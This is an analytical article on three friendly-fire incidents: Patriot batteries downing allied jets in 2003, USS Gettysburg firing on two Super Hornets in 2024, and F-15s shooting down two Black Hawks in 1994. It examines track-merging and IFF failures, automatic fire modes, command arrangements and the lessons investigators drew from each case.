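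The screen now shows a friendly jet and a second, silent track on the same course at the same speed. They look like a pair of fighters, or an enemy following a friendly aircraft home. If the battery fires at the silent track, the only aircraft its missile can find is the friendly jet. The gap between the tracks shrinks as the jet approaches, but they will not merge until the jet is about 49 kilometers away, more than three minutes later.

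Engineers could widen the gate to two kilometers, but the computer would then merge the tracks of separate aircraft flying closer together than that, and one aircraft's friendly reply might cause an enemy to be labeled friendly too. Correcting the radar's direction is better. If the battery and the ship can both see 20 aircraft, the battery's 20 tracks will all be off from the ship's by the same angle, which reveals the error. If each reports only one track, the mismatch could come from a misaligned radar or from two different aircraft.

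Merging can go wrong in several other ways:

| Fault | How it arises | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate track | Radars disagree about position or time, or two units report one object under different numbers | Only one of the tracks carries the friendly reply |
| Swapped identities | Two aircraft cross, and the computer continues each track with the other's reports | The friend gets the hostile label and the enemy the friendly one |
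| Stale track | Reports stop, and the computer keeps moving the symbol along its old course | The real aircraft reappears elsewhere as a new track with no label |
| False track | Interference or stray echoes produce reports where there is no object | The crew fires at nothing, and the missile may find a friendly aircraft |
| Spread of a wrong label | One unit mislabels a track, and the data link carries the label to the others | Every unit shows the same mistake |

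### Launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot batteries put their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any launch. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, so the software could still work at full speed against a ballistic missile, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

The battalion involved in the next accident had already nearly shot down a Navy F-18 before the invasion, its soldiers later told a reporter. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes the soldiers watching an incoming missile on their screens in the battalion's operations center in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. False missiles became so common that the soldiers tried to work out how to tell them from real ones, and the battalion commander demanded an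 explanation from Raytheon.

Crews had little time for such checks when a missile was real. A battery had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a short-range FROG-7, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Intelligence officers had also told the battalion to expect heavy attacks with chemical warheads near Karbala, a chokepoint on the road to Baghdad.

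### The order of 2 April

Just after midnight on 2 April 2003, two F/A-18s, one flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, were near Karbala on their way back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts US Central Command's summary of what happened on the ground. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the command center, which marked the path of White's jet as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and judged that it was aimed at the battery and the troops it was defending. Soldiers at both batteries and the command center became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

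Riggs, relying largely on unnamed sources, adds that the symbol on the firing battery's display indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile. The display also gave a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position. The soldiers had learned to distrust missile symbols, but this one did not resemble any of the false missiles they had seen before.

The tactical director at the command center then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. White's jet crashed into a lake west of Karbala, and searchers recovered the pilot's body ten days later.

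Automatic mode needs no further authorization to fire, so the safeguard had turned what still sounded like a routine preparatory order into the decision to fire.

The soldiers could have called up the track's speed, which might have shown that it was an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone checked. A battery about 100 miles to the south had more time. According to Riggs, its screen showed the other F/A-18 first as an unknown and then as a ballistic missile. Despite an order to launch, the officers there waited to examine the flight data, and the second jet survived.

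### What the second report was worth

As with a repeated IFF challenge, a second battery's report is strong evidence only if the two batteries are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose the first report leaves even odds that the missile is real, and the second battery would detect a real one 90 percent of the time. If the batteries' errors are unrelated and the second has a 1 percent chance of a false report at that moment, its report multiplies the odds by 90, raising the chance that the missile is real to about 99 percent. But if whatever fooled the first battery would also fool the second 60 percent of the time, the odds rise only to 1.5 to 1, a 60 percent chance that the missile is real.

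The two batteries near Karbala used the same type of radar and similar software. If the jet's flight path or some interference could produce a missile symbol at one, it could easily do so at the other. The command center had no radar, so its symbol came from the batteries' reports. All three groups of soldiers were confident on the basis of at most two detections, which probably shared a cause.

Early-warning satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, would have provided a more independent check, because a misread heat source is unlikely to occur at the same place and time as a radar error. Satellites do make mistakes. GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a Defense Department review of the 1991 war, counts at least 60 false missile alarms and attributes most to misread infrared detections.

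*Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Douglas, 2003), an Army paper on the lessons of the campaign, lists failures to receive ballistic missile warnings over Link 16. A battery that received no satellite warning in 2003 therefore could not tell whether there had been no launch or the warning had not arrived.

### A misread jet or a missile that never existed

Central Command and Hawley disagree about what the symbol represented. The summary described by The Washington Post states that the soldiers mistook White's jet for a missile, but does not explain how a radar could confuse the two. In Hawley's 2017 account, the symbol was a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own radar to guide itself at the end of its flight. It searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

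The Army command in charge of Patriot partly supports Hawley. According to the Arms Control Association, the command's report on the war found that electronic signals had interfered with one another on the crowded battlefield and that this could have contributed to the loss of the American jet. But Hawley's 2007 review describes the F/A-18 as misclassified, which is closer to Central Command's version. In Riggs's account, the command center's screen showed one missile and one unknown track while two F/A-18s were in the area. If those two tracks were the jets, there was no separate false track.

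Both accounts may be partly right. Postol, who also blamed interference between Patriot radars in the Tornado case, argued that when an aircraft is at certain altitudes and the radars are certain distances apart, its echoes can produce a false object with the height, speed and descent of a short-range ballistic missile. If this happened near Karbala, the F/A-18's own echoes produced the false missile, which would help explain why the jet was close enough for the interceptor to find. In that case, checking the track's speed might not have exposed the error. Investigators may never settle the matter because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

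The accounts also differ on who decided to fire. Central Command says the command center ordered the launch of two missiles, but Hawley maintains that the director never meant to order a launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* also reports, without details, a finding that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. Even so, a Central Command spokesperson said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

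An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, concluding that there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley considered this recommendation unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. Public accounts do not establish whether the director received the reprimand.

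The battery to the south shows that a crew with more time could question the label, so the board's criticism has some merit. But the director had only seconds, and would first have had to realize that the order had launched anything. Giving an order without knowing its effect was a serious mistake, but it was predictable because the safeguard depended on everyone remembering the mode.

### Patriot units connected mainly to each other

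The Defense Science Board's task force found that American air defenses lacked a shared air picture. Patriot batteries, the Navy's Aegis ships and AWACS, the Air Force's radar aircraft, did not routinely exchange tracks and match them to one another. They lacked the communication links, the ability to match tracks from different sensors and an overall design for sharing information. A Patriot battery could therefore be "very much alone", connected at best to its own battalion headquarters.

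Several units agreed too readily in this accident, and all of them were Patriot units. Links within the battalion let them reinforce a shared error, but they lacked links to AWACS and Aegis, whose sensors were the most likely to expose it. A different radar with different software might have shown a friendly jet where the batteries saw a missile.

Better links would not have settled every case. Douglas criticized the lack of emphasis on connecting Patriot to the joint data network in Kuwait, but noted that Patriot would probably be the only system to detect short-range ballistic missiles. The absence of a missile on an AWACS screen would therefore have proved little. AWACS would have helped mainly by confirming that a friendly aircraft was at the same position. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon test director, told SpaceNews that commanders should tell Patriot crews which aircraft are likely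 to be overhead. This is sensible, but on 2 April the batteries' radars were already showing friendly aircraft in the region, and soldiers who know that a jet is nearby can still believe that a missile is coming too.

Defense Department regulations, as well as equipment, may have kept the pictures separate. One briefing to the task force covered the limits those regulations placed on track correlation.

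The Army began making changes soon after the war. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios that connected battalion command centers to higher headquarters, and software that better identified, classified and matched tracks. In the Army's 2006 software test, Hawley still saw dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections far too often. That test also included a larger battalion command post, modeled on the operations room of an Aegis cruiser, because the Army had accepted that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement alone.

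The task force had placed much of its hope in a successor called MEADS, which was to connect closely with other air defense systems and replace Patriot by about 2015. The Pentagon decided not to field it, and American involvement in its development ended in 2013, according to DOT&E's *Patriot*, an account of that year's tests. In a flight test in October 2012, Patriot did work with Aegis and another missile defense system, THAAD, while each engaged its own targets.

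This was encouraging but did not reproduce the conditions of 2003. DOT&E reported that the latest Patriot software had not had a demanding test of how well it worked with other systems. The office was still urging the Army to test Patriot in joint exercises with many different aircraft, sensors and weapons. It also found, for the third major software version in a row, that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements. In 2017, Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in software tests, especially when events departed from the script.

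In a similar case at sea, degraded data links and identification equipment contributed to USS *Gettysburg* firing on two friendly Super Hornets in December 2024, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

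## USS Gettysburg fires on two Super Hornets, December 2024

Unlike the Patriot batteries of 2003, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* had a regular link to other types of sensors. Its crew could identify a friendly jet by its Mode 5 reply, by the position it reported over Link 16, by tracks shared through the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), or with help from an E-2D radar aircraft overhead. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, all four methods had problems, and *Gettysburg* fired a missile at each of two F/A-18F Super Hornets that were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet moments after its two crew members had ejected, and the other narrowly missed.

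The Navy published its investigation on 4 December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarizes it in one paragraph. The full report is 152 pages long, but the Navy blacked out many of its conclusions, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

### A cruiser that had barely sailed with its carrier

*Gettysburg* was responsible for defending the whole carrier strike group against air attack. According to CAPSS, an Indian think tank, the air defense commander was aboard the cruiser and the officer in overall command was aboard *Truman*. This arrangement depends on the two crews knowing each other's habits, and they had little chance to learn them. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that before the deployment, the Navy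 cut a ten-day group exercise to two days because it was short of oilers, the ships that refuel others at sea. A strike group official told investigators that the crews never had time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

*Gettysburg* and the rest of the strike group then spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart. They operated together on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. *Gettysburg* entered the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before *Truman*'s aircraft first struck the Houthis, the Iran-backed group in Yemen that had been attacking ships in the area for more than a year.

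*Gettysburg* took no part in planning those strikes. Investigators found that members of the watch team in its combat information center, where the crew directs the ship in combat, did not understand the strikes' timing, the plan for the jets' return or how the Houthis might respond. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air defense briefing, but the air and missile defense commander had not fully approved it, and some units involved never received it.

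### The night of 21 December

The investigation gives times in Zulu, the military name for Coordinated Universal Time. Yemen is three hours ahead, so the launches at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. were just before 2:30 a.m. local time on 22 December. Press accounts that use local time give times from shortly before 2 a.m. to about 3 a.m.

| Zulu time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The strike group launches its attack on Houthi targets in Yemen |
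| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond with cruise missiles and drones, and commanders reassign strike jets to air defense |
| Before 11:25 p.m. | A new watch takes over in *Gettysburg*'s combat information center, and the ship reduces its radar coverage while a helicopter lands |
| 11:25 p.m. | *Gettysburg* fires at a Super Hornet that has been refueling other jets, and a voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" |
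| 11:26 p.m. | *Gettysburg* fires at another Super Hornet |
| Until almost 11:30 p.m. | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to stop |

The Houthis responded sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* that ships and aircraft spent several hours defending the group. A US official said in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* that the defenders shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air.

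*Gettysburg*'s captain told investigators that the reassignment of the strike jets came as a surprise, and called superiors to voice concern. With more jets in the air on new tasks, the original plan became less reliable for predicting which aircraft would return and when. As the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged. Observers aboard *Gettysburg* came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. If that had been true, an unidentified object flying toward the carrier would almost certainly not have been friendly, whether or not the IFF was working.

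Two of the jets still in the air appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the watch team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Public accounts do not establish whether the Aegis software or a sailor first classified them as missiles.

The crew of the refueling jet saw the launch and assumed the missile was chasing a drone until it turned toward them. They ejected, and the pilot heard the missile explode after the parachute had opened. A helicopter crew that saw the missile overhead told investigators there had been no warning before the shot, according to Ubiratã Online, which republished a Business Insider article on the report.

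### How the second missile missed

Accounts of the other missile differ. The Washington Times (2025) reports that it "deactivated before impact", which could mean that someone aboard *Gettysburg* stopped it. In testimony recorded in the investigation, the jet's crew said they had just seen the explosion ahead when another missile rose and corrected its course toward their aircraft. The pilot lit the afterburners and told the weapon systems officer to wait one more second before ejecting. They watched the missile's motor burn out. It then passed one to two plane lengths behind them, shaking the aircraft, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both said they saw it explode in the water.

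A Super Hornet is about 60 feet long, so the missile passed 60 to 120 feet behind it. This fits The Aviationist's figure of 100 feet but not Business Insider's "few feet". "Deactivated" may be a loose description of the motor burning out, which does not disarm the missile or stop it from steering. The passages that reporters have quoted do not explain why the missile missed. The pilot's acceleration is a plausible reason, because a missile without power loses speed each time it turns.

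*Gettysburg* also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. US Central Command's first statement mentioned only the jet that was lost. Within days, a source told Fox News that two jets had been lining up to land, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet*. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in January the Navy's vice chief, Admiral Jim Kilby, said *Gettysburg* had fired on "F/A-18s", plural.

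### Almost five minutes without an order

At 11:25 p.m., the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a contact that others had identified as a cruise missile. The "Stop shooting at us" call followed. Word spread of a possible friendly fire incident, for which the Navy has the code word "Bittersweet." But for almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the admiral, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire.

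US naval forces use command by negation, which means a subordinate such as the air defense commander may act without asking, and a superior who disagrees must step in. If the superior says nothing, the shot goes ahead, as it does when the operator of a weapon in automatic mode is undecided.

*Gettysburg* fired again only about one minute into the five. An order in that minute might have prevented the launch, and Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the investigation found the admiral should have stopped it. One minute is not much time to hear a confusing report, believe it and reach the right person on the right circuit. The remaining four minutes are harder to excuse, because the third jet was still exposed to a crew that had already made the same mistake twice.

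### What was wrong with the equipment

**IFF.** Several watchstanders told investigators that the ship's IFF failed often. They described "stale IFF video", which probably means that the display kept showing old replies. At other times it showed no Mode 5 replies. The system also failed to match replies to CEC tracks, so those tracks lacked the evidence that would have identified them. The Navy has not said publicly which of these faults kept the crew from identifying the two Super Hornets as friendly.

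Many people knew about the problem in general, but the failures were intermittent, so a sailor might see IFF working on one watch and failing on the next. Reports of the failures were not passed properly up the chain of command. The sailors who had just come on watch did not know IFF was malfunctioning. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that CEC was down that night and that the crew knew but did not report it. He wrote this in February 2025, ten months before the Navy published its findings, and named no sources. The investigation does appear to list CEC among the ship's deficient equipment. If CEC was down entirely, the trouble matching IFF replies to CEC tracks must have occurred on other occasions.

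The ship's Link 16 data link had been deteriorating for weeks, with regular outages. That evening's three-hour outage had ended more than two hours before the shots, so it cannot explain them by itself. The absence of PPLI messages, in which each aircraft reports its own identity and position, was more relevant. Eyer gives two explanations for it: a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16, and a software fault that left such messages stuck in the ship's computer. An aircrew might have corrected the first problem, but the software fault would have hidden even a jet that was transmitting normally.

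The E-2D radar aircraft also had trouble with its radar. Its crew could otherwise have tracked the jets from above while *Gettysburg*'s coverage was reduced. Public accounts do not describe the fault or establish whether anyone told the cruiser's crew about it.

The crew had deliberately reduced the cruiser's radar coverage to land a helicopter. The ship's main radar, the SPY-1, is powerful enough to harm a helicopter on approach, so the crew shuts down a large part of it during landings. Full coverage returned only shortly before the engagements. According to Eyer, at least one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the tanker before the helicopter landed, but the ship misidentified the jet when the jet was detected again. If this is correct, the gap in coverage broke the track, and the system lost the friendly label attached to it.

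Eyer also writes that the ship automatically challenges a target in Mode 5 before firing and cannot shoot at one that gives a valid reply. This safeguard works only if the reply reaches the part of the system that controls the missile, and Eyer says the software sometimes delayed Mode 5 messages on the way there.

### Evidence that the jets were friendly

According to The Washington Times, the report refers to "multiple data points" that should have shown the new watch that the aircraft were friendly. The public accounts do not list them all, but several are clear. The jets were flying toward a carrier that was recovering its aircraft. The carrier's crew had to know which jets were still due to land, even if *Gettysburg*'s did not. The legal officer saw friendly symbols, so at least one display in the strike group correctly marked the jets as friendly by about the time of the launch.

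Eyer adds two less certain details. One operator aboard *Gettysburg* identified the tanker from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the computer did not pass the message on. Someone aboard *Truman* announced on the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for others to notice. This fits the finding TWZ reported that *Gettysburg*'s crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

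The Navy calls the missing behavior "forceful backup", which means speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. Investigators found that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The Maritime Executive points out that anti-ship missiles in the Red Sea often left crews only seconds to decide. A crew that expects such a missile may feel that it has only seconds too. If the investigators are right, however, this case differs from the 2003 loss of the Tornado, when one isolated battery had about a minute to decide.

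Fatigue may have made speaking up harder. The investigation mentions physiological and psychological factors that could have reduced the watch team's understanding of events. It was the middle of the night, after hours of attacks, and the crew was unsure whether they had ended.

### Was the decision to fire unreasonable?

Investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given the "totality of information available". They also found that the captain had "low situational awareness", that the watch team could not help restore it, and that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had limited the options. They found that action at several levels could have prevented the shots.

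The IFF fault made a missing reply much weaker evidence that a contact was a missile. Suppose that ten returning jets approach the carrier for every cruise missile, and that missiles never reply. If one jet in 100 fails to reply, a contact with no reply is ten times as likely to be a missile as a jet, a probability of 91 percent. If the ship's equipment loses half of the jets' replies, that probability falls to 17 percent. A watch team that did not know about the fault would see the same screen in both cases.

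Even with only a 17 percent chance that the track was a missile, firing might have been right if the captain had to choose at once. With two people in the jet, firing minimizes expected deaths if a missile that got through would kill more than ten people, and a hit on a carrier with thousands aboard could easily do so. The case against the decision therefore rests mainly on the finding that there was time to check. A call to the carrier could have identified the jets with almost no effort. The strength of this argument depends on how far away the jets were when *Gettysburg* fired, which the public accounts do not give.

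### Blaming the captain for a decision made with faulty software

At a briefing on the investigation, a senior surface warfare officer said that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting this and other Aegis deficiencies. *Gettysburg*'s crew therefore had not caused the fault that helped hide the jets, and they could not have repaired the software themselves.

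The Navy can consistently admit that a software problem withheld one important kind of evidence and still fault the captain's decision, because it judged that decision on the evidence that remained. The captain also did not need to understand the software to know that the ship's IFF was unreliable, since watchstanders had seen it fail repeatedly. Investigators concluded that the captain could have understood and reduced the risks from both the faulty equipment and the poorly prepared watch team. Telling each new watch not to rely on a missing IFF reply would have been an obvious first step.

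More than 30 American surface warships took part in the fighting in the region, and the fault alone evidently did not lead their crews to shoot down friendly jets. Better captains may not explain the difference, because the other ships may never have had a failed IFF display, a broken data network, reduced radar coverage and a new watch on the same night.

"Available" is also ambiguous, because the information could be on the captain's own screen, with a sailor across the room, or with someone on another ship. The finding about low situational awareness suggests that much of the information never reached the captain. If so, the way the ship and the strike group passed information along was at least as much at fault as the captain's reasoning from it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators blamed the captain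 most, but also found people up and down the chain of command partly culpable because they missed warning signs, kept concerns to themselves or relied too much on the ship's technology.

There is a strong case for placing more of the blame higher up the chain of command. Early in the deployment, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system *Gettysburg* used to work with other units, including its identification and shared tracking functions. The strike group left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, admitted he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the group's equipment and proficiency.

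Eyer goes further and maintains that the Navy's engineering command delivered the software with known faults and did not tell the ship. One of them, which delayed electronic warfare reports, had been known since 2021. The surface warfare officer said the Navy "discovered" how widespread the IFF problem was, which suggests that headquarters did not know its full extent beforehand. Both accounts could be true if they concern different faults. If the Navy did withhold a known IFF fault, it would bear much more of the responsibility, though the captain would still have had the crew's experience to go on.

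The Navy's one-paragraph summary gives a narrower explanation than the investigation. It cites poor integrated training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the strike group, but does not mention equipment. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists the malfunctions in the ship's IFF and the E-2D's radar. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that both the deficient equipment and the inadequately trained watchstanders mattered, which is closer to the full findings.

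The captain, Justin Hodges, left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him, but in naval usage "relieved" can simply mean that a successor took over. According to The Washington Times, Hodges had completed a standard two-year tour. The Navy says it took action against everyone involved in the shooting, but it has not published names or penalties, so outsiders cannot tell whether it acted against any of the senior officers faulted in the investigation.

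## Two Black Hawks shot down by F-15s over northern Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of *Gettysburg* had been on guard against attack for hours and thought a missile might be seconds away, but the F-15 pilots were under no such pressure. The sky was clear, the helicopters were slow and threatened nobody, no software had suggested what they were, and both pilots flew past for a look. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024) compared the two cases within days of the *Gettysburg* shots. The 1994 case is useful because it cannot be explained by automatic classification or lack of time, two common explanations for such mistakes.

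### The last 17 minutes

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft north of the 36th parallel to protect the Kurds there. The Black Hawks served a small Army headquarters at Zakhu, just inside Iraq. That morning its outgoing commander was taking his successor to meet Kurdish leaders in Irbil, much deeper in the no-fly zone. British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser flew with them.

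An AWACS radar aircraft was patrolling over Turkey to track friendly aircraft and warn them of threats. The helicopter crews called it when they entered Iraq and again when they left Zakhu for "Lima", the code name for Irbil. The controller who took the second call did not know which town Lima was and did not look it up. Seventeen minutes later the helicopters flew into a mountain valley, and their radar and IFF returns faded from the AWACS screens.

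The F-15s' job was to search the zone for Iraqi aircraft before the day's other flights arrived. The times below come from the Air Force accident investigation board's timeline, reproduced in Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). They appear to be in Coordinated Universal Time. Stars and Stripes (1994) gives times four hours later, probably local time in Iraq.

| Time | F-15 pilots | AWACS crew |
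|---|---|---|
| 7:13 | | An officer puts an arrow on the senior director's screen where the helicopters faded. Nobody responds, and it disappears after a minute |
| 7:15 | The lead pilot checks in | The reply is that nothing relevant has changed |
| 7:20 to 7:21 | They enter the zone | A controller deletes the helicopters' symbol |
| 7:22 | The lead reports a radar contact 40 nautical miles away | "Clean there" |
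| 7:23 to 7:24 | | The helicopters' IFF replies return intermittently, and a helicopter symbol reappears on the senior director's screen |
| 7:25 | The lead reports the contact again, at about 20 nautical miles | "Hits there" |
| 7:26 to 7:27 | | The IFF replies become continuous. A controller marks the track "unknown" |
| 7:28 | The lead flies past and reports two Hinds, a Russian-built attack helicopter that Iraq used. The wingman follows and says, "Tally two" | |
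| 7:29 | The lead tells the wingman to arm and announces the engagement | |
| 7:30 | Each pilot destroys one helicopter with one missile | |

### One good reply and several failures

The lead F-15 pilot challenged the contact in Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. Coalition aircraft were supposed to change their Mode 1 code from 42 to 52 on entering the zone, but the Black Hawks were still sending 42. Other Black Hawk pilots said they routinely did the same and that nobody had told them it was wrong, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), in which the General Accounting Office, Congress's investigative agency, reviewed the Air Force investigation.

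The board's president concluded that the wrong code had prevented a Mode 1 reply, which GAO called an error. An Air Force task force had found that, at the settings the pilots described, the F-15s should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever its code. The AWACS was receiving both modes from the helicopters at the time. The pilots may have misremembered their settings, or the mountains may have blocked the replies. The helicopters' Mode 2 codes were correct, and according to GAO the standing orders listed Modes 2 and 4 as the main ways to identify friendly aircraft. The lead pilot's briefing before takeoff had specified Modes 1 and 4.

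Nobody has explained the Mode 4 result. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot reported a positive reply at first contact, but nine days later the pilot testified that it had lasted only a second and called it an anomaly. Two more attempts by the lead and one by the wingman got no reply. The board listed several possible causes, including faulty interrogators, the wrong interrogation mode, mountains blocking the signal, garbling between the two helicopters and wrongly loaded codes. The commander of the US Army in Europe objected to the last because the board had no evidence for it. If the brief reply was genuine, it also counts against wrong codes, which should have prevented any valid reply. Blocked or garbled signals fit better. In tests after the shootdown, the lead's interrogator worked, but the wingman's could not display Mode 4 signals from the test set, so the wingman's failed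 attempt is weak evidence that the helicopters did not reply.

One valid encrypted reply should have counted for more than the failures that followed. Suppose that half of all challenges to a friendly helicopter in those mountains fail, and that an interrogator wrongly shows a valid reply from an enemy aircraft once in 1,000 challenges. One success and two failures are then about 125 times as likely from a friend as from an enemy. A pilot who was initially 99 percent sure that the contact was hostile should then have judged it slightly more likely to be friendly than hostile.

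### Why the AWACS crew did not warn the pilots

Four officers aboard the AWACS had access to data showing friendly aircraft near the F-15s' contact, but the board found no evidence that any of them recognized it. In the final two minutes, the F-15s and the helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart, so a useful warning had to come before the visual pass.

Part of the reason was that the crew divided its work between one controller for aircraft on their way to and from the zone and another for aircraft inside it. Leveson, Allen and Storey explain in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that crews did not usually hand helicopters over from the first controller to the second, because most helicopter flights stayed near the border. On 14 April, the controller responsible for the zone did not know the Black Hawks were in it. The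 other controller knew they were in the zone but thought they were still near the border.

When the radar returns faded, the AWACS crew assumed that the helicopters had landed and deleted their symbol. The senior director later explained that commanders on the ground were seeing the same picture by data link, and that a symbol in a guessed position would have misled them. But removing the symbol misled the crew, because their screens then showed no friendly helicopters in the zone.

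The crew was also flying its first mission together, after one simulator session instead of the required two. The simulator's list of friendly aircraft did not include Black Hawks. The mission crew commander had flown only once in three months and was not currently qualified. Two experienced instructors were aboard to help, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other was napping.

An officer aboard, called the Airborne Command Element, knew about the intercept and had the authority to stop an engagement. Standing orders required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to this officer, who therefore expected them to ask before firing. Meanwhile, the officer was considering whether the contact was bait for an Iraqi trap. The pilots had reason to believe the officer was listening and may have taken silence as consent.

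### Helicopters listed "as required"

The daily flight order mentioned the Black Hawks but gave "as required" instead of flight times. The Army changed its helicopter schedule from day to day, and its updates came too late for the next day's order. The Army also had no procedure for sending them to the Air Force planners. A 1991 reorganization had eliminated a post responsible for coordination between the Army and the Air Force.

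The F-15 pilots also believed theirs were the first aircraft in the zone, because the rules required fighters to search it before anyone else entered. The Army helicopters had an official exemption for their frequent trips to Zakhu, but nobody had told the fighter pilots.

F-16 pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters, so the head of their squadron had made sure to get the helicopter schedules for them. F-15s normally flew high, and the head of their squadron had not obtained the schedules. The general in charge of the operation, an active F-16 pilot, saw the schedules at F-16 briefings and assumed that every squadron had them.

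### A four-second look

The rules required the pilots to identify the aircraft by sight. The lead pilot flew past at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side of the helicopters and 300 feet above them, and had three to four seconds to look. In that time he was also trying to avoid the mountains, making a radio call and pulling out a guide to helicopter silhouettes. The wingman's pass was shorter and farther away.

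Each Black Hawk carried six American flags, each two feet by three. At the closest point of the lead's pass, a flag would have looked about a third as wide as a full moon, and only for an instant. When the board had other pilots repeat the pass with an F-15 and a Black Hawk, they could neither see the flags nor identify the helicopter, so the lead's pass provided very little evidence that the helicopters were not Black Hawks.

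Black Hawks do not normally look much like Hinds, but these two had large fuel tanks mounted on the sides, where a Hind carries weapons on stub wings. None of the training pictures the F-15 pilots had seen showed the tanks. The Army had taken the pictures from the ground, whereas a fighter pilot sees a helicopter from above. The Black Hawks were green and Iraqi Hinds were brown and tan, but against a green valley the Black Hawks' color mainly made them harder to see.

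Even a correct identification of the type would not have established which country the helicopters belonged to. The lead pilot told GAO that no Iraqi flag was visible and that the helicopters were not acting in a hostile way. The pilot assumed they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, but accepted that they could have been Syrian or Iranian. The fighters had time for a second pass. According to the mission director, they could have returned to Turkey, refueled and still caught the helicopters before they crossed the 36th parallel.

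### Three explanations

The board described a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force's headquarters and ended with the lead pilot misidentifying the helicopters and his wingman failing to admit that he had not identified them. The Independent summarized the findings as a series of human blunders. An Air Force official familiar with the case counted more than 130 separate mistakes. On this view, correcting almost any of the important mistakes would have saved the helicopters, and new procedures and retraining should prevent a repeat. An Air Force task force likewise concluded that the shootdown did not indicate a larger problem in the service.

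Scott Snook, an Army officer who had survived friendly fire and held a doctorate in organizational behavior, offered a different account in the book *Friendly Fire* (2000). His central idea is "practical drift", which the book's publisher, Princeton University Press, defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each group adjusts the rules to suit its own work, and when nothing bad happens, the adjustments become normal. They become dangerous when one group relies on another to follow the written rule. If this is right, a long run without accidents is poor evidence of safety, because drift continues during that time. Before the shootdown, the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours over three years without a major accident.

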